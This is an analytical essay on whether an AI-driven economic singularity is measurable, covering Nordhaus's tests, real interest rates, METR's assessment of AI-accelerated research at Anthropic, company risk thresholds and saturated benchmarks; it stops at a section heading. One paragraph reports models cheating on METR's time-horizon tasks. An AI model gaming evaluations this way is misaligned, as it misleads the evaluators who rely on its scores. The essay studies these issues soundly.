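| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | It should also approach 100% | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% to 6.4% in 1960–2012, and information equipment from 1.8% to 3.7% | Positive, but over a century away |
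| Are the statistics hiding a boom? | Unmeasured gains in computing should appear as productivity growth in the industries that use computers | No broad acceleration outside the computer industry in 1987–2014 | Negative |

The 2015 version had two other tests in place of those for σ and hidden growth. One was whether the price of capital goods was falling faster and faster relative to wages, and the other was whether wage growth was speeding up. Both tests were negative. In private business, for example, real pay rose by 2.6% a year in the 1990s but only 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2013.

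Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Four years later, he published the final version in a journal under the same title (Nordhaus 2021). In its opening, which Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls that conclusion tentative but says the tests can give early warning signs.

The test for hidden growth looks for unexplained productivity gains in industries that use computers. If official figures understate how much computers have improved, then airlines, for instance, have been using better inputs than anyone recorded, and the unrecorded improvement should show up as higher airline productivity. The test misses computing products that consumers buy for themselves, which Nordhaus put at about 2.5% of GDP. He calculated that understating productivity growth in those products by 10% a year would understate growth in the whole economy by only 0.025%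 a year. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times his figure. That is a quarter of the productivity growth he reported for 2000–14, though still far short of a singularity.

His estimate of a century is less secure. He extended the recent rise in capital's share in a straight line and found that it would reach 80% around 2100, the level at which growth passed 20% in his simulation. But in his model the share does not rise in a straight line. The values he used in the simulation imply that when the share is 40%, it should at first rise by about half a percentage point a year, or slightly more, which is close to the trend he measured. The data therefore look much as they would at the start of his simulated singularity, but housing costs or measurement problems could have produced a similar rise, as he acknowledged.

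Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* concludes instead that the failure of four of Nordhaus's six predictions may show that the model is wrong, not that a singularity is far away. That seems right for singularities with other causes. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that computers had not begun to take over the American economy by about 2014, but very weak evidence about whether AI could later speed up its own development.

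### The tests in 2026

Another decade of data could look better for a singularity than Nordhaus's did without showing anything extraordinary, because productivity growth had been so slow that even an ordinary boom would turn his negative result positive. In August, Klein (2026) wrote in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that such a boom might be about to begin, a much weaker claim than that growth had become explosive. He recalled that the last boom started around 1996 and lasted about eight years. Output per hour grew by 3.6% a year, compared with 1.7% before, and then growth returned to the old rate. A few years of productivity growth above 3% would be weak evidence of a singularity, because a boom of that size has already happened without one.

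Nordhaus's trend gives a benchmark for capital's share of income. His projection starts from about 40% in 2015 and implies about 45% in 2026. A figure near 45% would only mean that the old trend had continued. To suggest something new, the share would have to be well above that, and the increase would have to come from AI replacing workers, not from higher rents or less competition.

Information capital, meaning information equipment and intellectual property, made up about 10% of American capital in 2012. Its share has probably risen since then, given how many chips AI companies have bought. To reach 80%, it would have to grow about 36-fold relative to other capital. That would take more than 200 years at its average pace since 1960, or about 20 years if it grew 20% faster than other capital every year. The test also captures only part of the AI building boom, because official statistics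 class the shell of a data centre as a structure.

The investment may be better evidence of what companies expect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites a study by Wachter and Wachter, who inferred from technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that GDP growth should be high, though with great uncertainty. If the companies are wrong, the spending will have raised the share of information capital without producing the growth, so this test could not distinguish an investment bubble from the early stages of Nordhaus's singularity.

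### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a way to look ahead instead of waiting for the statistics. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed a test based on real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. Either expectation makes lenders scarcer and raises real rates. The test thus covers both a singularity that makes everyone rich and one that kills everyone, though it cannot distinguish between them.

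A standard simplified version of the relationship is

r ≈ ρ + p + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *p* is the yearly probability of extinction and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add 28 percentage points to the interest rate, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction would add five points. Uncertainty about future income lowers the interest rate, because people save more as a precaution.

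Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first described the test in a blog post. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their evidence includes comparisons between countries, which show that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Earlier research, which often used short-term rates, had found little or no such relationship.

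Interest rates in 2026 still show no sign that investors confidently expect explosive growth. According to Haver Analytics, forecasters have raised the real policy rate they expect in the United States from about 0.7% to 1% since January, though they also expect the policy rate to fall again later. If the whole increase reflected higher expected growth, and γ were between 1 and 2, it would imply 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. In an interview recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). Klein thinks that, judging by the 1990s, real rates are now too low if a productivity boom lasts.

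Low rates do not rule out a substantial chance of a singularity, though. Andrews and Farboodi point out that money from a bond would be worth nothing to its owner if everyone were dead or everyone had all they could want. If investors see a probability *q* that one of these will happen within 30 years, the price of a 30-year bond should fall by the fraction *q*, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − q)/30. A probability of 10% adds only 0.35 percentage points, so rates could still look normal, while 50% adds 2.3 points and 90% adds 7.7.

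Ordinary causes can easily move interest rates by a third of a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI will affect rates. They also report that one governor, Stephen Miran, argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the underlying rate down strongly.

### When good news about AI lowers rates

Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate the effect of AI from these other causes. They examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases made investors expect explosive growth, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters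 on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

They compared the results with randomly chosen dates and with dates of other economic news, and checked that no three releases accounted for the pattern. Thirty events is a small sample, and several releases came close together. But if the pattern is real, investors seem to change their view of the whole economy in response to AI, though not in the direction the simple test assumes.

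In the standard model with γ at 2, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd response to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI might go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of what they earn and so bid up the price of safe bonds. Or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

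In a model by Caleb Maresca, the gains from AGI go to people who own risky assets and not to everyone who buys safe bonds. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumed that a household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived, and found that competition for wealth could raise interest rates well beforehand. These models don't show which effect is stronger in reality, but they mean that neither high nor low rates have a single interpretation.

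Another objection concerns the assumption that people value extra money less as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that this holds when growth brings more of the same goods, but may not when it brings new ones. If people expected a treatment that added decades of healthy life, for example, they might save as much as possible to afford it. Expecting a singularity could then lower interest rates.

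Because so many effects are possible, the interest-rate test is most useful for ruling out the claim that most investors are confident that explosive growth or extinction is close and expect the gains or losses to fall on people in general. A sudden jump in long-term real rates with no change in inflation, debt or monetary policy would be worth investigating, but it would only be evidence of what investors believed, and they could be wrong.

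### How late the statistics would be

Output figures are better than interest rates for confirming explosive growth, because they record what has happened, while interest rates reflect what people expect. They already show that no economic singularity is under way, since world output would have to grow about ten times as fast as it does now to meet Davidson's threshold. But a singularity that began with AI research would be slow to appear in them.

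Part of the delay is the time it takes to put inventions to use. Nordhaus mentions the objection that businesses needed years or decades to learn how to apply steam power and electricity. AI might spread faster because companies can deliver it over existing networks, but hospitals, factories and building sites would still have to reorganise their work around it.

Statistical methods add to the delay. American statisticians publish their first estimate of output about a month after each quarter ends, then revise it, sometimes for years. This hardly matters when the economy changes slowly. But in the earlier example with r = 2, software becomes infinitely good after 41 months, and its quality would roughly quadruple between the end of the thirteenth quarter and the first estimate for that quarter. An annual series, such as the one for information capital, would contain only three observations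 of the whole process.

Some of the change might never appear in these figures. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at what the company spends on it, because there is no sale price to record. If AI made a laboratory's researchers ten times as productive on the same budget, the recorded value of their research would hardly change. Recorded output would rise only when the laboratory sold something better or its customers produced more. Bond traders could react much sooner, within minutes of an announcement, but they couldn't react to a model that the laboratory kept secret.

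## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Good's mechanism would show up in a laboratory's records long before it showed up in output statistics, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on what companies chose to publish about them. The best independent evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, for which it is fairly easy to check whether a model has succeeded.

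### What METR examined

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used to train models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on an agreed range of topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores instead of running its own tests.

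METR explains that a large acceleration would have been surprising because research gets harder as it advances and depends heavily on compute. Progress could still speed up, but only if some other input grew very fast.

### How much faster

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

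The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Any index of this kind also has to place easy and hard tasks on one scale, which requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made about 13 months of progress in a year, hardly an acceleration, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress.

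METR's overall figure of about two also draws on evidence besides benchmarks. The staff wrote that they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. They offered this range as a judgement, not a calculated result, although Zvi labels it a confidence interval. Most project members accepted the twofold estimate, but some disagreed.

The unreleased models strongly affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. With the later models included, a lasting change of pace looks more likely.

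Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic's published estimate left out. These figures don't show progress getting faster by the month, since the first was only a minimum and the last covers additional models.

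METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, the period used for comparison, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. If the normal pace was 25% faster than Anthropic's pace in those years, for example, the increase would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. The index could also exaggerate progress because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, and that some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen further.

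### What caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have produced much of the year's progress if Anthropic kept adding chips at its old rate, but that steady growth would not explain why the pace changed.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is much less secure. METR warns that the number is very uncertain, Infobae reports, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The people METR interviewed gave different explanations. According to Brinsa, one researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

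If the 80% figure is right, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI accounts for the rest of the doubling. But nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved in October 2026 without AI. If a company hires people and adopts better tools in the same months, its records alone won't cleanly separate the two effects.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. There were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

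### Why a doubled rate is not yet a singularity

A steady rise in the score on an index such as AECI roughly corresponds to exponential growth in the efficiency of the underlying software. If the score starts to rise twice as fast and stays at that pace, efficiency grows exponentially at a faster rate, not hyperbolically.

The table compares three imaginary laboratories whose pace of progress has just doubled. At the first, the pace stays at the new level. At the second, it doubles again every 12 months. At the third, it doubles again after 12 months, then after six, then after three, and so on. The figures show total progress since the first doubling, in years of progress at the old pace.

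| Pace of progress | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 21 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles once | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Doubles ever sooner | 2 | 4 | 6 | infinite |

After a year, an observer could not tell the three laboratories apart, and after 18 months the second and third would still look the same. METR had about a year of data from the period of faster progress.

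Another way to interpret the doubling is to ask how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to produce it. Suppose that each gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring a further gain *s* times as large. That gain brings another, *s*² times as large as the first, and so on. If *s* is below 1, the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

In the growth law, this is also the factor by which feedback eventually raises the pace of progress if outside inputs such as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rate. An *s* of 0.5 doubles the pace permanently, but progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs only if *s* is above 1. AI could therefore permanently double a company's pace without causing self-sustaining acceleration.

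If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which makes *s* about 0.4. With METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3, and the same share for AI, *s* would be about 0.2 or 0.6. All three values are below the threshold of 1, but they assume that the pace has settled at its new level. If it is still rising, *s* could be higher, even above 1, because a laboratory whose research was going to accelerate without limit would also reach a doubled pace at some point. *s* could be lower if part of the gain came from staff learning to use a new tool, which can happen only once.

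METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information.

### Naam's critique

Six weeks before METR's report, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that AI was contributing far too little to its own improvement to set off an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expected "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of other technologies.

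If Naam's measure of strength is equivalent to *s*, he estimates *s* at between 0.1 and 0.2, which would mean AI has raised the pace of progress by only about 11% to 25%. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has modelled AI's effect on research, expected a similar speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate of *s* is well above what these figures imply. It falls between the two values from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which are about 0.6 if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive and about 0.3 if they were twice as productive.

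Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings are good evidence that he was wrong about Anthropic, though he would be nearly right if the correct estimate were as low as 1.1. Much of the case for acceleration depends on the scores of the unreleased models, which he had no access to.

The new data don't refute Naam's main claim, however. METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, not whether progress would continue to accelerate if the company stopped adding people and chips. The data suggest that the feedback is stronger than Naam thought, but they don't show that it is strong enough to sustain itself. Naam acknowledged that he might be wrong and called for better data.

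### Code and the share of work that AI leads

Companies also publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This share doesn't measure how much faster research went. If people write the other 20%, the company might be producing five times as much code as it would without AI, or the same amount with a fifth of the human effort. The share also can't rise much further once AI writes most of the code, even if output keeps growing. Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, yet the volume of code each contributor produced rose from 2.5 times its old level then to eight times in the second quarter of 2026.

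Anthropic's automation index aims to cover all of its AI research. In September, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. One defect is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Another is that the share of work AI leads doesn't determine how much faster the work goes. If the 26% refers to working time and AI reduced that time to nothing, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the pace could rise by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35. For the pace to double, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead, which fits what staff told METR about AI assistance.

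Extrapolating the index is also risky. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. If the share was 1% in February, a straight line from there through the August figure reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in early 2027. Neither curve allows for the last few tasks being the hardest. Scores on another internal Anthropic test, which measures whether models can substitute for its researchers, have not risen steadily. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2.

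### From lines of code to research

In July, Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were doing from the eightfold rise in code. He presents the result as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. His simplest model multiplies two kinds of work, coding and everything else, each weighted by the share of time it took before AI. If AI helps only with coding, research output per person rises by

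U = M^β

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With *M* at 8 and β at one-half, *U* is about 2.8.

Kwa shows that *U* hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other tasks, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made each hour of coding perhaps 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their time on it, and each hour needs to be only about five times as productive. Between these two cases, *U* stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

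The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at one-half after asking people what seemed reasonable. *U* is exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and about 4.3 if they spent 70%.

Kwa gives other reasons the figure could be too high. AI may help most with the code that matters least, and adjusting for this gives 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier experiment, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though the estimate was very imprecise. Combining both adjustments reduces *U* to about 1.8 to 2.1. Some new code may be barely useful, such as an elaborate display that nobody would have built by hand. A reader of Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where his team could test ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa settled on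 a central estimate of about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps with other work too.

This is an increase in what a researcher gets done, not in how fast the company's models improve, because progress also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If researchers work 2.5 times as fast but compute stays at its usual level, AI research advances about 1.7 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

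### What staff report

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to report that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October. According to The Indian Express, this was double their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The median answer in a March survey was a fourfold gain.

The next table converts these figures into a pace of progress. One column uses Greenblatt's weight for labour, and the other uses one-third, which follows from Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending.

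| Estimate | Researcher speed-up | Pace, labour weight 0.55 | Pace, labour weight one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, allowing for longer code | about 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff, March | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic staff, October | 12 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The October polls imply that progress should be almost four times as fast if we use Greenblatt's weight, which is far more than METR found, but only a little more than twice as fast if we use the lower weight, which nearly removes the contradiction. The result therefore depends as much on the choice of weight as on whether the staff are right. In addition, the models that METR assessed had finished training by October, so they could not yet reflect most of the work that staff did that month.

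METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's productivity differs from a company's pace. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for chips, and may fail. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey for similar reasons, including the small sample and the framing of the questions.

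Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the fourfold figure would literally mean. AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author considers this very unlikely. Respondents may have been thinking only of the tasks for which they use AI most.

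In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People use AI for many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, so the gain in speed on those tasks overstates the gain in value. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

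METR had already found that people could be wrong even about whether AI was helping them. In a 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without, assigned at random. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The trial used models from early 2025 and only 16 developers, some of whom had little experience with AI tools, so it is very little evidence about Anthropic's staff in late 2026. It is still a good reason to check people's estimates of their own speed-up before accepting them.

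METR later began a new experiment to see how things were changing. Bowley explains that it failed because developers had become so used to AI that many would not take part if they had to do some tasks without it. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part, the results will understate how useful it is. METR judged the data too compromised to give a reliable result, so posts that cite the study as proof of an 18% gain are mistaken. A laboratory running such a trial on its own researchers would probably have the same problem.

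### The thresholds companies have set

Anthropic has chosen a doubling of its rate of progress as a warning level. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, said the company was still far from a lasting "AI-attributable doubling". In August, its public risk report said AI was speeding up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version of the August report was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought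 it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November. In remarks quoted by Zvi, she said that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic is at the threshold or just past it if the total pace counts, but only at about 1.7 on METR's central figures if the doubling has to come from AI alone, as the April wording suggests. Because the true figure could be 1.3 or 3, the estimate doesn't show which side of 2 the company is on. A company that waits for a clear answer before acting on its policy will act late.

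The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

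The two companies' thresholds are better understood as levels at which a company should take more precautions. Neither marks the start of a singularity, since even a permanent fivefold increase in pace corresponds to an *s* of only 0.8 if AI causes all of it. But a twofold or fivefold increase could justify the precautions whether or not growth ever becomes explosive.

### What Anthropic withheld

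Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. The full report was about 100 pages long, and the public version omits material including analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

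Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His argument is reasonable for details of which methods worked, but weaker for a figure such as the growth in research output relative to an earlier year, which would help outsiders judge the acceleration without revealing how to reproduce it.

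Anthropic's risk report in February, earlier than the November report, also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Zvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's motives don't settle the question either, because a company might want to exaggerate its progress to investors before selling shares, or understate it when facing calls for regulation.

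There are better reasons to give METR's verdict some weight. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to their models. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming its own forecast. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, including that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to know by how much. The claim that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is therefore fairly credible. Outsiders have a much harder time assessing the 80% attributed to AI and the absence of bottlenecks, which matter most for predicting whether the pace will keep rising.

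Tests of public models can fill only part of the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, evaluates these models' skills in AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models 2, 3 and 4 were much of the reason METR believed the change of pace was lasting, but they were not public when it completed its assessment of Anthropic.

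## Capability tests and claimed discoveries

People outside the laboratories can test the models that companies release and check the discoveries they publish. Both test scores and published discoveries advanced very quickly in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score rose from 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March to 99.9% by early September. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 that many mathematicians consider the most important in their subject.

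Many people would expect to see leaps like these at the start of a singularity, but steady progress can produce them too.

### How steady progress produces a sudden leap

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. The table shows how often a model finishes the task as it makes fewer mistakes.

| Error rate per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 30% | almost none |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 22% |
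| 1% | 61% |
| 0.3% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Each row has about a third of the error rate of the row above. If each improvement takes three months, the model improves at a constant exponential pace. But someone who saw only the scores would see almost no change in the first three months, then a rise to 22%, then a 39-point jump in the next three months, then an apparent slowdown.

How large a gain appears also depends on how it is measured. When a model's score rises from 0.50% to 62.7%, the share of points it earns grows 125-fold, but the share it misses falls by a factor of less than three. Neither figure is the true rate of progress. Capability indexes try to address this problem by putting many tests on one scale. A large jump in score can still matter in practice, because a model that completes 61% of its tasks is useful and one that completes 0.5% is not.

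### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents on games without giving them instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all the games.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from that day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model, and these two differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier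 work.

The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Keeping its earlier work helped Astra far more than extra reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

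Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large gain. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score. If the original score was about 7.8%, Sol would have scored around 23% with those settings.

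A newer result makes the harness look even more important. Strands Agents, which develops software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. This is a developer's claim about its own product, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a model from July could have nearly solved the test without further training, and much of the apparent progress between July and September came from better use of existing abilities.

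OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the test's ceiling. In a comment published with OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change". ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but declined to claim that it was AGI. Doing well at new games does not settle whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's own definition of AGI concerns economic work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the company gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

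### When a test reaches its ceiling

A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. A model slightly better than Astra and a model a thousand times better would both score about 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test can no longer distinguish faster progress from slower progress or none. OpenAI reports that Astra also saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, with a score of 98%, and the security test ExploitBench, with 100%. Someone who followed only these scores would see progress stop and could miss a singularity that began later.

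Researchers can write a harder test, but scores on it usually start near zero. To connect the old scale to the new one, they need models that score somewhere in the middle on both. The faster models improve, the fewer such models there are. The time a test takes to saturate depends on how hard its designers made it and how much effort companies put into beating it, as well as on how fast models improve, so it does not measure acceleration by itself.

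METR's time horizon has no maximum value, but measuring it reliably requires tasks long enough that models often fail them. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people known lengths of time, fits a curve to the model's success rate, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and one or two changed results can move the estimate a lot. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

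Cheating also makes the estimate less certain. In June, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and did not treat the figures as robust. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, passing 40 honestly, failing 30 and cheating on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are therefore longer than the model's 50% horizon by the first method, but shorter by the other two.

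Longer tasks would restore the measure for a while. At the long-run pace of a doubling every seven months, tasks ten times as long would keep it usable for almost two years. If the doubling time halved, they would do so for less than one year. Longer tasks are also slow to prepare, because somebody has to time skilled people doing them. A real acceleration would therefore make the measure unusable when observers most needed it.

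### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

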